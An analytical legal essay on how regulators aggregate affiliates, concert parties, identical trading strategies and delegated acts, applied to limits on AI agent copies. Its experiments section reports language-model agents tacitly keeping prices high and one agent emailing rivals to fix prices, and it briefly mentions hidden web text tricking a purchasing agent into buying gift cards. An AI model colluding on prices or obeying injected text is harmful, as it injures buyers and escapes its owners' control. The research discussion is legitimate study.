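The Affiliates Rule took effect on 29 September 2025 and was in force for only six weeks, which left little time to see how well it works. According to Egan, Fisch and colleagues' *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*, BIS suspended it for a year as part of a trade deal with China, which in return suspended its new export controls on rare earths. The suspension covers the affiliates of all listed companies, whatever their nationality. It was due to end on 9 November 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it to 10 January 2027. Until then the old rule applies, and a new subsidiary escapes the restrictions until BIS lists it.

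The rule's brief use doesn't show whether the test worked well or badly. BIS suspended the rule for diplomatic reasons after only six weeks, and a temporary licence allowed many deals in allied countries during that time.

### Control without a percentage

A shareholder with 49 percent of a company may have a contract that lets it appoint the whole board. The SEC's definition of control covers contracts as well as votes, so the company is that shareholder's affiliate. But the 49 percent stake is too small to meet OFAC's 50 percent threshold. Jenner & Block's *The 50% Rule Is Dead; Long Live the 50% Rule* describes OFAC's rule as a bright line that the agency has historically applied to nominal ownership, not control.

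Legislators have also used the word "affiliate" in AI laws. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), or SB 53, places extra duties on "large frontier developers". A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It counts as large if it and its affiliates "collectively had annual gross revenues in excess of $500 million" in the previous calendar year (DLA Piper, 2025). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also has a $500 million revenue threshold.

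The reference to affiliates stops a rich company from avoiding the revenue threshold by placing its AI work in a poorer one. Suppose a subsidiary that trains a frontier model has revenue of 40 million dollars, and its parent has 480 million in advertising revenue. The subsidiary alone would be far below the threshold, but their combined revenue of 520 million makes it a large frontier developer. The parent does not become a frontier developer merely because its revenue counts. The duties fall on whoever trained the model or started the training.

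"Affiliate" is usually defined by control, which makes the combined revenue hard to predict in close cases. Suppose a technology company owns 30 percent of an AI start-up, supplies all its computing power and has one seat on its board. A 50 percent ownership rule would exclude the investor's revenue. Under a control test, the answer depends on what the contracts let the investor decide. If it can veto the start-up's budget and cut off its computing power at a month's notice, a regulator might well find control, though the investor's lawyers would argue that others hold 70 percent of the shares.

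The tests produce different results even in simple cases. This table shows whether each test groups B with A, a company on the Entity List.

| Ownership of B | Tax law's parent-subsidiary test | 50 percent rule | Control test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A has 85% | Yes | Yes | Almost certainly |
| A has 50%, a stranger has the rest | No | Yes | Depends on who can decide |
| A has 49% and appoints the board | No | No | Yes |
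| A has 30%, an unrelated listed company has 25% | No | Yes | Usually not |
| A has 50% of M, and M has 50% of B | No | Yes | Depends on who can decide at each layer |

The fourth row shows that a bright-line rule can also cover too much. Two listed companies that dislike each other may be unable to agree on anything, including diverting goods, but their stakes still add up to 55 percent.

### Certainty and the 49 percent problem

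The main advantage of a percentage is that a business can work out its position without asking anyone. An exporter who knows that two listed companies own 30 and 25 percent of a customer only needs to add the two figures. But exporters often don't know these figures. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) admits that ownership can be hard to find out, particularly for private companies, and that its public screening list would no longer name everyone under restriction. Exporters are also strictly liable under the rule, so BIS can penalise them for an unlicensed shipment even if they did not know who owned the customer. If they cannot determine the percentage, they must resolve the doubt before shipping, apply for a licence or find an exception that fits.

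With a control test, even someone who has read every contract may not know what a regulator will conclude. Combining such a test with strict liability would be harsh, because an exporter would be liable for missing a private agreement about board seats that it could not see. It seems better to use strict liability with tests based on ownership percentages, and to penalise people under a control test only if they knew the relevant facts or an official had already told them that two companies count together. HMRC gives this kind of notice through its directions.

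Because a percentage threshold is known in advance, a listed company can keep its stake in a subsidiary just below it. Lowering the threshold helps a little. At 25 percent, the company would have to give up more than three quarters of a subsidiary to free it from the rule, which is a real sacrifice if the new owners are independent but not if they are friends. A lower threshold also catches more companies that the listed owner does not control. BIS asked for comments on whether 50 percent was too high, but it has not yet addressed the replies because the rule is suspended.

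BIS combined its 50 percent rule with case-by-case judgment. A large minority stake by a listed entity, or a shared director, is a "red flag" that requires the exporter to investigate further. The committee that runs the Entity List can add a company in which listed entities own less than 50 percent if it has specific grounds to think the company is a risk. It can also exempt a company above 50 percent that poses no significant risk of diversion. Most exporters would then need only the percentage, and officials would use their judgment on the few companies that somebody has reason to suspect or defend. This looks like the best of the available designs, provided that officials have time to review those companies. If they rarely look below 50 percent, the percentage alone will decide most cases, and owners will keep their stakes at 49 percent to avoid the rule.

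### Adding up computing power

In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applied both grouping by ownership and a new kind of grouping to AI chips. Until then a Chinese company that could not buy advanced American chips could rent them. BIS had concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A data centre operator in a third country could therefore buy the chips lawfully and sell their use to a customer who was not allowed to have them. The new rule is meant to close this route, according to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

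The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. Exporters of advanced chips now need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that supplies a significant amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The same applies if a customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters there, so a Chinese group cannot avoid the requirement by renting through a subsidiary in Dubai. The data centre has to investigate who owns its customers, directly or indirectly, and who controls them. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products, are exempt.

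BIS also had to define "significant" in the rule, which meant deciding which machines to count together. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of how much computing the chips can do. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones, which are centres on a network that share resources, balance their workloads and copy data between them so that they work as a whole. An operator with two sites that each supply 7 million units to a Chinese customer would exceed the threshold, with a total of 14 million, only if the sites are linked.

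This test depends on how the machines work together, not on shareholdings. It suits the training of large models fairly well because the chips have to exchange data constantly, so a customer who avoids the threshold by using separate sites also loses much of what makes a large cluster useful. It suits the running of finished models badly. A customer who wants to run thousands of copies of an AI agent can put half of them at each of two sites, and two sites of 7 million units will serve about as well as one of 14 million. BIS gives both the training and the running of advanced models as reasons for the rule. For running models, a better test would add up everything a customer and its affiliates rent, wherever the machines are. But the operator of one data centre cannot see what its customer rents from another, so customers would have to report it or BIS would have to collect the figures.

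Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power they supply to such customers from the rest. This may be a sensible way to comply, but an operator deliberately trying to stay under the threshold would do the same. The firm suggests that businesses consider commenting on the threshold and the aggregation method before the deadline of 19 January 2027.

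The new rule also handles time differently from the tax code. If a data centre buys its chips for permitted customers and later begins to supply a restricted one above the threshold, it needs a licence for the change. Centres that already served such customers have 90 days to get one. A data centre can change customers quickly, whereas a group of companies may change little from one December to the next.

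### What ownership can settle for AI copies

The ownership tests cannot be applied to AI agents themselves, because agents have no shareholders and nobody holds a percentage stake in a copy. But every agent runs on somebody's account, computers and credentials. Once a record links each agent to a company, the tests can be used to group those companies.

That is enough to cover Mr Costa's employer. Suppose its owner forms a second company and starts 24 more purchasing agents there. One person owns 100 percent of both companies, so all 48 agents share the original 500 dollars a day, and adding more agents would not raise that amount. If the second company belonged to the owner's husband and the owner ran it, an attribution clause for spouses would make the agents share the same 500 dollars.

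The harder step is to link each agent to a company, and the three signs can point to different companies. An outside contractor might run a purchasing agent on its own servers, with its own subscription to the model, while the agent pays with the client's card and logs in to suppliers' websites with the client's passwords. The agent should count with the client for a spending limit, because it uses the client's card, but with the contractor for a limit on computing power, which the contractor supplies. An agent can thus belong to different groups for different limits, as the two companies in the *Vogel* example do for different tax rules.

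For spending, a bright-line rule works better with agents than with companies, because a payment either comes from the company's account or it does not. There is no equivalent of holding 49 percent of a company to stay below a majority-ownership threshold. Mr Costa could still get around the rule by putting the agents' purchases on his personal card and claiming the money back as expenses. To prevent this, the rule could follow the tax code's treatment of options and count an account as the company's whenever the company funds it or repays what the agents spend from it.

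Other limits need something closer to the control test. For agents, control could mean the power to start an agent, instruct it, stop it or withdraw its credentials. More than one party will often have some of these powers, including the developer that hosts the model, so the rule would have to specify which powers count. For a budget, the power to give the agent tasks and money seems right.

The tax code's method of testing group membership on one day of the year would miss nearly all instances, since an instance may start at noon, spend 400 dollars and end five minutes later. The total has to include every agent that drew on the group's budget during the period. Keeping this total is more work than checking a share register once a year, although software can do most of it.

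Ownership tests can only link owners whom somebody has already identified, so they don't work for some agents. If a thief steals a company's password and starts ten agents with it, the account leads to the victim. If someone downloads a model and runs it on a home computer, paying from an account in a false name, there may be no link to any company.

Rules that add up ownership stakes also can't group firms whose owners are separate. Two such firms with no shares in each other have zero identical ownership, even if their directors have agreed to buy up the same scarce part. The figure is also zero if the directors have never met but both firms run copies of one purchasing agent, and the copies decide to buy the part on the same morning.

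## Grouping by coordination, and the case of identical copies

Suppose the scarce part is a medical pump, and the government limits each buyer to 1,000 a month. Mr Costa's employer and a rival with separate owners each buy 600. If their directors agreed to this beforehand, a regulator can fairly treat the two firms as one buyer of 1,200. If copies of one agent placed the orders and the directors never met, hospitals run short just as quickly, but there is no agreement for the regulator to find.

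Lawyers have long experience with grouping actors that coordinate. For identical copies, the closest precedent is one clause of a US commodity rule, and the regulator's staff largely stopped enforcing it within six months.

### Acting in concert

Anyone who acquires 30 percent of the votes in a British listed company must normally offer to buy out the other shareholders. Two allies could otherwise avoid this by taking 16 percent each, so the Takeover Code, the rulebook of the UK's Takeover Panel, counts together the votes of people who are "acting in concert". The definition in the Panel's *Instrument 2022 6B* (2022) covers people who cooperate under an agreement or understanding, "whether formal or informal", to obtain or consolidate control of a company or to frustrate a bid for it. They need not own shares in each other.

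Around New Year 2015, three investors bought shares in Rangers, the Glasgow football club, and within days so did a company linked to the family trust of the businessman David King. Together they held just over 34 percent of the club. CMS Law-Now's *Acting in concert revisited* (2017) notes that King did not make the purchase himself and, according to those involved, had no apparent control over the company that did. The Takeover Appeal Board still found that he had acted in concert with the three investors, and he had to offer the other shareholders 20 pence a share. CMS Law-Now concludes that there is no fixed way for a concert party to form, and that the Takeover Panel looks through corporate structures to see who is behind a purchase.

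Under the US Securities Exchange Act, anyone with more than 5 percent of a listed company's shares must disclose the stake. Section 13(d)(3) counts people who act as a "group" to acquire, hold or dispose of shares as one person. Three funds with 2 percent each must therefore disclose their combined 6 percent stake if they act as a group.

American courts accept circumstantial evidence of such a group, including calls shortly before a purchase, matching trades, or a history of joint campaigns, but they do not have to infer a group from it. In *Hallwood Realty Partners v. Gotham Partners* (2002), investors had talked to each other and bought into the same partnership, but the trial judge found no agreement between them, and the appeals court upheld that finding. In *CSX v. Children's Investment Fund* (2011), the same appeals court sent a case back because the trial judge had inferred a group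 without specifically finding that the funds had combined to buy, hold or sell shares they owned.

Under the SEC's October 2023 guidance, whether investors form a group depends on all the facts, since people can act together without an express agreement. Shareholders who only exchange views about a company do not form a group. But if an investor privately tells others that it will soon disclose a large stake, because it wants them to buy first, and they buy as a result, they may form a group with that investor. Nobody needs to have promised anything, but someone must have communicated something and someone else must have acted on it.

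### What a presumption changes

Private understandings are hard to prove, so the Takeover Panel presumes them between companies with certain links. Its *RS2022 2* (2022) explains the presumptions in force since February 2023. A company is presumed to act in concert with any company that it controls, that controls it, or that is under the same control. Control here means 30 percent of the votes or more than half of the equity. A second presumption covers any company in which the first company holds at least 30 percent of the equity, and any company that either of them controls. The law firm Charles Russell Speechlys notes that the earlier threshold was 20 percent.

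Suppose company A owns 32 percent of B, and B controls C. They buy 12, 10 and 9 percent of a target, 31 percent in total. Without a presumption of cooperation, the Panel would have to prove that the three cooperated, and it would lose if it found no emails or witnesses. With the presumption, it has to prove only the shareholdings. A, B and C must then show that they did not cooperate, and they lose if there is no evidence either way.

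It is difficult to prove that no understanding exists. According to the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys, a bare statement that the parties have no relationship is not enough. Akin Gump, also a law firm, thinks a company is unlikely to rebut the presumption in advance by showing that it is a passive shareholder or does not know what the other holds. Baker McKenzie's *Takeover Panel confirms changes to acting in concert definition* quotes the Panel, which applies the presumptions "absent compelling evidence to the contrary" and considers relief from a particular rule once someone has traded and the facts are known.

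This is severe, but usually the consequence is that a company must buy fewer shares or make an offer, and nobody goes to prison because of a presumption. The Panel has kept to the approach since. Reed Smith's *UK Takeover Panel consultation fine tuning the UK Takeover Code* reports that in July 2026 the Panel proposed amending a note on the definition. The proposal was part of a package that Baker McKenzie's *United Kingdom Takeover Panel consultation miscellaneous Code amendments* (2026) describes as generally minor and technical.

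None of these presumptions would apply to the two pump buyers, who have no ownership link. A legislator could write a new presumption for firms that run the same agent, but would need a reason to believe that such firms usually act together.

### The commodity rule on identical strategies

The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) limits how many futures contracts a speculator may hold in certain commodities, so that no single trader can build a position large enough to distort the price. The CFTC's *Aggregation of Positions* (2016) explains that, under Rule 150.4, a trader must add to its own contracts those in any account whose trading it controls, those of any account or company in which it owns at least 10 percent, and those of anyone with whom it acts under an express or implied agreement. Owners who trade independently can be exempt from the 10 percent test.

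An owner with at least 10 percent of a company must count all of that company's contracts as its own. If the company holds 400 contracts, a 10 percent owner adds 400 to its total, not 40. Several commenters asked the CFTC to count only the owner's proportional share. The CFTC refused, partly because ownership changes from day to day and would be laborious to track, and partly because a large owner may be able to influence all of a company's trades.

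The rule also requires anyone who holds or controls positions in more than one account or pool with "substantially identical trading strategies" to add those positions together. (A pool is a fund that trades commodities with its investors' money.) Passive investors in pools are generally exempt from counting the pools' contracts, and the CFTC was concerned that a trader could use this exemption to get around the rule by splitting one large bet among several pools that all make the same trades. The CFTC therefore made the requirement override the exemptions and apply to stakes of any size.

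Under this clause, unlike under the 10 percent test, the CFTC counts only the investor's proportional share. Industry groups had warned that someone with 10,000 dollars in each of two index funds, each worth a billion dollars, might have to count two billion dollars of positions. The CFTC answered that this investor has a position of 20,000 dollars.

Suppose the limit is 1,000 contracts and three funds hold 400 each, or 40 percent of the limit. Whether anyone is over the limit depends on how the funds are connected:

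| Connection between the funds | What counts together | Total |
|---|---|---|
| One manager controls the trading of all three | All their contracts | 1,200, over the limit |
| Three managers agree to buy together | All their contracts | 1,200, over the limit |
| A passive investor owns 20% of each, and the strategies are identical | Her share, 80 from each | 240, within it |
| A passive investor owns 90% of each, and the strategies are identical | Her share, 360 from each | 1,080, over the limit |
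| Managers and investors are all unrelated, and the strategies are identical | Nothing | 400 each, within it |

The last row corresponds to the pump case. All three funds may sell on the same afternoon because they follow the same formula, and together they affect the price as one trader with 1,200 contracts would. But the clause applies only where one person holds or controls positions in several of the funds, so identical strategies alone do not make them a group.

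In its comment, the advocacy group Better Markets wanted the CFTC to go further. It argued that traders who follow a commodity index have an implied agreement because they trade en masse on an explicit, programmed common strategy. The Commission did not adopt this idea, which would have come very close to a rule for AI copies.

Even the narrower clause, which took effect on 14 February 2017, was soon limited in practice. In July, two associations of fund managers complained that the CFTC had not defined "substantially identical" or said how to measure it, so managers could not tell whether they were complying. CFTC staff (2017) acknowledged the concern in Letter 17-37 of 10 August and undertook not to recommend enforcement of the clause unless someone used look-alike accounts "in order to willfully circumvent" the limits.

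The staff renewed this relief in 2019 and 2022. In June 2025 the industry asked for it to continue until the CFTC amends the rule, and FIA, MFA and SIFMA AMG's *No-Action Relief from Certain Position Aggregation Requirements under Commission Regulation 150.4* (2025) said it had worked as intended. Ropes & Gray's *Welcome Relief CFTC Staff Extends No-Action Relief on Position Aggregation Requirements* (2025) confirms that the staff agreed in July. The CFTC's *Agency Information Collection Activities Under OMB Review* (2026), published on 1 May, still describes Rule 150.4 as subject to that letter. The clause therefore remains in the rule, but since 2017 the staff have treated it as a ban on deliberate evasion.

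That fits oddly with the rest of the system. FIA's *Little News is Good News* (2026), a briefing for futures traders, says that exceeding a position limit is a strict liability offence, so intent is irrelevant. A trader who exceeds the limit by accident is liable, but under the relief a trader who exceeds it only because of look-alike pools is safe unless the staff can show a motive. The investor in the table can keep her 1,080 contracts if she bought into three similar funds for ordinary reasons.

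The complaint about measurement was fair, but it is less serious for AI agents. Two fund managers may describe their strategies in the same words but trade differently. An examiner can give two copies of an agent the same thousand situations and record how often they act alike.

### Parallel conduct and the antitrust rule

In US antitrust law, Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade, but rivals who behave alike have not necessarily made one. In *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954), a cinema in suburban Baltimore could not get new films because each distributor had separately refused to supply them. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict for the distributors. A jury could consider parallel behaviour as evidence of an agreement, but it was not conclusive proof of one.

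*Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) applied this at an earlier stage of a lawsuit. Customers complained that the regional telephone companies had stayed out of one another's territories. The Court held that the complaint should be dismissed because each company had its own reasons to stay in its territory, and the customers had alleged no facts suggesting an agreement. Lawyers now look for "plus factors", such as secret meetings, or a price rise that would lose a firm money unless its rivals followed.

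In 1962, the legal scholar Donald Turner gave a practical reason for this restraint. When a market has only a few sellers, each has to consider how the others will respond to a price cut. A court can order them to stop meeting, but it can hardly order them to ignore their rivals when setting prices. Richard Posner replied that firms choose to keep prices high in this way and could choose otherwise, so the law could punish them. Courts have mostly followed Turner.

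An older case is a closer analogy to AI copies. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of a Texas cinema chain sent the same letter to eight film distributors, asking them to impose minimum ticket prices on competing cinemas. Each letter named all eight as recipients. The distributors largely complied, and the Supreme Court upheld a finding of conspiracy without proof that they had spoken to one another. It was enough that each distributor took part knowing the others had received the same invitation.

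A software vendor's instructions to its agents could work like that letter. If the vendor tells every copy to keep prices above a certain level because rivals' copies will do so too, the firms that knowingly adopt the agent have arguably accepted an invitation. There is no invitation if the vendor only tells each copy to maximise its owner's long-run profit, and two such copies that arrive at the same high price are in the position of the Baltimore distributors.

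This question does not arise for copies inside one company. Under *Copperweld v. Independence Tube* (1984), a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary cannot conspire with each other, because they are a single actor. Being a single actor helps an antitrust defendant but restricts someone subject to a budget, because all the copies must share one allowance.

### Rivals that share a pricing algorithm

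Courts have applied these principles to firms that buy pricing software from the same supplier. In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group* (August 2025), guests of hotels on the Las Vegas Strip sued over software that recommended room rates. On appeal they challenged only each hotel's licence with the vendor, having dropped the claim that the hotels had agreed among themselves. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled against them, holding that buying the same tool as a rival is not in itself a restraint of trade. The hotels could ignore the recommendations, and the guests did not allege that the software pooled the hotels' confidential data.

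The case for finding coordination is much stronger when competitors pool their data. The US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, for using private information from competing landlords. The settlement that the department and RealPage proposed in November 2025 would bar the software from using competitors' private data when it recommends a rent. RealPage could train its models on such data only if the data is at least 12 months old.

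Two states changed their statutes in October 2025. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method used by two or more persons that relies on competitors' data to influence prices. The law bans using such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy and coercing anyone to adopt the algorithm's recommendations. A plaintiff still has to allege an agreement, but no longer has to plead facts that tend to rule out independent action. This makes a complaint less likely to be dismissed at the pleading stage, as the one in *Twombly* was.

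New York went further for housing. Its law, in force since December 2025, covers software that collects rents or similar data from several landlords, analyses them and recommends terms. A landlord who sets rents based on these recommendations, knowingly or with reckless disregard, can be treated as having made an unlawful agreement, even without contacting another landlord.

New York therefore accepts a shared mechanism in place of a meeting, but only if data from several landlords passes through it and the landlord was at least reckless. Neither state prohibits two sellers from charging the same price because they happen to run similar software. The pump buyers' agents pooled no data, so on these facts their owners would probably not be liable under either approach.

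### Experiments with language-model agents

Researchers can test whether copies act together without being instructed to. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, later revised), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had two agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. The agents could not exchange messages, but each saw past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for itself. The researchers told the agents to seek long-run profit and did not mention collusion, but prices settled above the competitive level. When the researchers added that undercutting a rival usually brings more sales, prices were lower but still above the competitive level. In their notes, agents that kept prices high often wrote that they wanted to avoid a price war.

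These agents were copies of one model, so it matters whether high prices depend on similarity. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), by Keppo, Li and colleagues, tested this by varying how similar the agents were. Two matching open-source agents set prices 22 percent above the competitive level. The figure fell to 10 percent when one agent gave less weight to future profits than the other, and to 7 percent when one had less data. Prices also fell when there were more competitors or when a language model was paired with a different kind of learning algorithm, but not when a larger language model was paired with a smaller one. High prices thus seem to depend more on agents having similar aims and information than on their being exact copies.

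Agents that can send messages may collude openly. In February 2026 Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, reported on a simulation in which models run competing vending machines. The company had told each model to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance over a year. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 emailed its three competitors to propose common prices of 2.50 dollars for standard items and 3 dollars for water, and they accepted. Nobody had suggested price-fixing, though the instruction was broad. A regulator could easily establish coordination here because the emails contain the agreement.

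Coordination can also spread through a population that has no overall plan. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), put 24 copies of a model into random pairs. Each copy picked one of ten letters and gained points if its partner picked the same one. The copies remembered only their last five encounters and did not know there was a wider group, yet the whole population settled on one letter. This is weaker evidence about firms' agents, because they are usually not rewarded for matching a partner.

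Some models also act differently when they believe they are interacting with copies of themselves. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had four models play a repeated game in which each player decides how much to contribute to a common fund. Telling a model that the other players were copies of itself, instead of "another AI agent", significantly changed how much it cooperated. A copy that reasons "the others will do what I do" has something like an understanding with them, even if they have exchanged no messages.

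Copies may also fail together without any strategy. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. The mistakes of larger and more accurate models were more alike, even when the models came from different developers. A rule that groups only exact copies would miss many of these shared errors.

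The pricing experiments use small, simulated markets, and some use models that are now old. They show that agents can keep prices up without exchanging messages or being instructed to collude, but not how often this happens among real firms, whose agents have different costs, data and instructions. Such differences should make it less common, based on the evidence from Keppo and colleagues.

### Whether acting alike should be enough

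Antitrust courts require proof of an agreement because they are deciding whether someone did wrong, and the penalties include prison and triple damages. A limit on pumps is meant to prevent shortages, and if 1,200 pumps leave the market on one morning, hospitals run short whether or not anyone conspired. So there is a good case that correlation can matter for a limit even when it doesn't prove guilt.

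How much it matters depends on the limit. Suppose 100 firms each run a copy of the purchasing agent, and each copy has a 1 percent chance per day of misreading a supplier's notice and placing a large order by mistake. On average there is one mistaken order a day, however similar the copies are. What similarity changes is how the orders bunch. If $n$ copies each err with probability $p$, and the correlation between any two is $\rho$, the variance of the number of mistaken orders is

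$$n\,p(1-p)\,[1+(n-1)\rho].$$

If the copies err independently, $\rho$ is 0, and the chance of ten or more mistaken orders on the same day is less than one in ten million. If they always err together, $\rho$ is 1, and all 100 place mistaken orders on the same day about once every hundred days. A regulator can ignore correlation if only the yearly total matters, but not if the aim is to prevent a sudden shortage, a bank run or a crash, because checking each agent separately would miss nearly all of the danger.

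This does not mean that the two pump buyers should share one allowance of 1,000. Neither firm can see the other's orders, and Mr Costa may not even know that his rival uses the same agent. If the rival bought 600 pumps at nine o'clock, Mr Costa's order for 600 at ten would breach the shared limit, and he could not have foreseen it. Many firms also act alike for good reasons. Hospital suppliers, for example, will order pumps when an epidemic starts, whether or not they use AI.

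An examiner could therefore get a fairer measure than raw similarity by giving the same news to copies of one agent and to agents from different developers. If the copies order together in 90 percent of the trials and the different agents do so in 70 percent, only the extra 20 points come from copying. If the gap is small, as the work on correlated errors suggests it sometimes will be, copying explains little of the problem, and the government would do better to cap everyone's total orders per day.

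If the gap is large, the limit should apply to someone who can see and change all the copies. For a hosted agent, this is the developer, which could delay some orders, cap how many its agents place in an hour, or alter the model so that its copies do not all respond to a notice in the same way. The pumps would count towards both each firm's own limit of 1,000 and a ceiling for that agent across all its customers. Such a ceiling would still make no sense for ordinary spending. If anyone can download the model, the developer cannot enforce the ceiling, and only the seller of the pumps or the government can hold the total down.

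A presumption in the style of the Takeover Panel would make this workable. Copies with the same model, nearly the same instructions and access to the same news would be presumed to act together for the purpose of the ceiling, unless the developer produced test results showing that they behave differently. Rewording the instructions should not be enough, because two differently worded prompts can produce the same orders. A firm that switches to an agent that really behaves differently escapes the ceiling, but it also makes a simultaneous rush less likely, so this kind of avoidance does no damage.

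None of this is needed within one company. The 24 agents that Mr Costa started count together because one principal controls them, even if no two of them ever act alike. The CFTC's experience is a warning against grouping copies by similarity instead. If a rule on copies applied only when someone proved that the copies' strategies were "substantially identical", a company could give each copy a slightly different task and argue about the wording for years.

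Exceeding the ceiling should lead to slower or smaller orders, with no penalty for firms that could not have known about the other copies. Punishment is still appropriate for anyone who deliberately spreads one plan over several apparently unrelated agents. The CFTC's staff left that case open to enforcement when they stopped enforcing the rest of the clause.

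## Attributing delegated acts: employees, subagents and tools

Mr Costa's 24 purchasing agents count as one actor because one company controls them. But agents can also write scripts, schedule jobs, pay for outside services and hire people, and the company has to decide how far down such a chain of delegation an act still counts as its own. Courts have long faced similar questions about employees and the helpers they bring in.

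### How agency law carries an act up a chain

American courts often follow the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a 2006 summary of the law by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars. The Restatement defines an agent as a person who acts on a principal's behalf and under the principal's control.

An agent has actual authority for an act if the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it done. Suppose a company tells Ms Bello, a buyer, that she may order supplies for up to 500 dollars a day. She has actual authority for a 400-dollar order, and the company must pay the supplier. Apparent authority depends on what an outsider reasonably believes about the agent's authority, based on what the principal has said or done. If the company has introduced Bello to a supplier as its purchasing manager and she orders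 pumps for 5,000 dollars, the supplier has no way to know about her limit. The company probably has to pay for the pumps too.

If a company counted only purchases made with actual authority, its limit would be useless. Bello never has authority to exceed the limit, so the 5,000-dollar order would not count towards the total. The company should count every purchase it has to pay for. It should also count any order it could have disowned but accepted, since a company that learns of an unauthorised order and keeps the goods usually ratifies it.

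Section 3.15 of the Restatement covers subagents. Suppose the company engages a procurement firm, which passes the work to a freelancer. If the firm had actual or apparent authority to appoint her, she is an agent of both the firm and the company. Her orders within that authority bind the company, and the firm is responsible to the company for her conduct. If Bello instead hires an assistant for the company, the assistant is another of the company's agents, and Bello is not responsible for his conduct merely because she chose him. This difference does not matter for a budget, because the freelancer and the assistant both spend the company's money.

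The law on accidents and other wrongs is narrower. Under section 7.07, an employer is liable for a wrong that an employee commits within the scope of employment, which covers assigned work and other conduct under the employer's control. If Bello carelessly hits a cyclist on her way to collect pumps, the company has to pay, even if it trained her well. If she hits one on Sunday while using the van to move a friend's sofa, the company ordinarily doesn't have to pay, because she is acting independently and not for any purpose of the company's. Section 7.08 adds liability for wrongs that apparent authority makes possible. If Bello uses her title to collect deposits from customers for pumps she never intends to deliver, the company may be liable even though she keeps the money.

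An employer is also usually not liable for harm caused by independent contractors. The Restatement defines an employee, for this purpose, as an agent whose principal has the right to control the manner and means of the work. A courier firm that chooses its own drivers and routes does not fit this definition, so the company that hires it is ordinarily not liable for its road accidents. The company may be liable in some cases, for example if it was careless in choosing the firm. But a contractor can still bind the company to a contract. A lawyer who settles a claim with the client's authority binds the client, even though the client has little say in how the lawyer works. A contractor's purchase can therefore count against a company's budget even if the company is not liable for the contractor's car crash.

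None of this applies directly to AI agents. A comment on section 1.04 of the Restatement describes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, so the user bears the consequences of a malfunction, as with any other instrument. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, allows software to form a contract when no human has reviewed the terms. A court can therefore attribute an AI agent's order to the company without deciding whether the software is a subagent.

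The law on subagents is still a useful model for passing authority down a chain. The test for scope of employment is less useful, because it depends partly on whose purposes the employee meant to serve. If hidden text on a web page tricks a company's AI purchasing agent into buying $300 of gift cards, it is hard to say whose purposes the agent meant to serve. The purchase can be counted against the company's budget without settling that question, because the money came out of the company's account.

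### Cash transactions "by or on behalf of" one person

A US rule on cash reporting counts transactions made on a person's behalf toward that person's total, without deciding who is liable for them. Banks must report cash transactions of more than 10,000 dollars to the Treasury. To deal with people who split their cash into smaller amounts, 31 CFR 1010.313 requires a bank to treat several transactions as one if it knows that they are "by or on behalf of" the same person and total more than 10,000 dollars in one business day. The bank adds up cash coming in separately from cash going out, and all its domestic branches count as one bank.

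Suppose three couriers, Ana, Ben and Cleo, visit three branches on the same Tuesday, and the bank knows whose money they carry:

| Transactions | Largest total | Report? |
|---|---|---|
| Each courier deposits $4,000 for the same café | $12,000 on behalf of the café | Yes |
| Ana and Ben each deposit $4,000 for the café, and Cleo deposits $4,000 of her own | $8,000 on behalf of the café | No |
| Ana deposits $6,000 for the café and $6,000 for a florist | $12,000 by Ana | Yes |
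| Ana deposits $6,000 for the café, and Ben withdraws $6,000 for it | $6,000 in and $6,000 out | No |

The third row shows why the regulation includes the word "by". Neither business comes near the threshold, but one person has handled 12,000 dollars in cash. The same can happen with an AI agent that works for several clients. If a procurement service's agent buys 600 pumps for each of two hospitals, each hospital is within its limit of 1,000, but the agent has bought 1,200. Whether to add the purchases together depends on what the limit is for. A cap on what each hospital may buy needs only "on behalf of", while a cap that protects the supply of pumps may need "by" as well.

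In 2012 the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network told banks to presume that separately incorporated businesses are independent, and not to combine their totals just because they have the same owner. A bank should combine them if it finds that the businesses do not operate independently. Signs of this are shared staff and premises, or repeated payments from one company's account for another's bills or the owner's personal expenses. Ms Hale's three café companies share one kitchen and staff, so they would have one total. If she owned a café and a garage across town with separate employees and accounts, they would have two totals, although the tax code's ownership tests would put them in one group.

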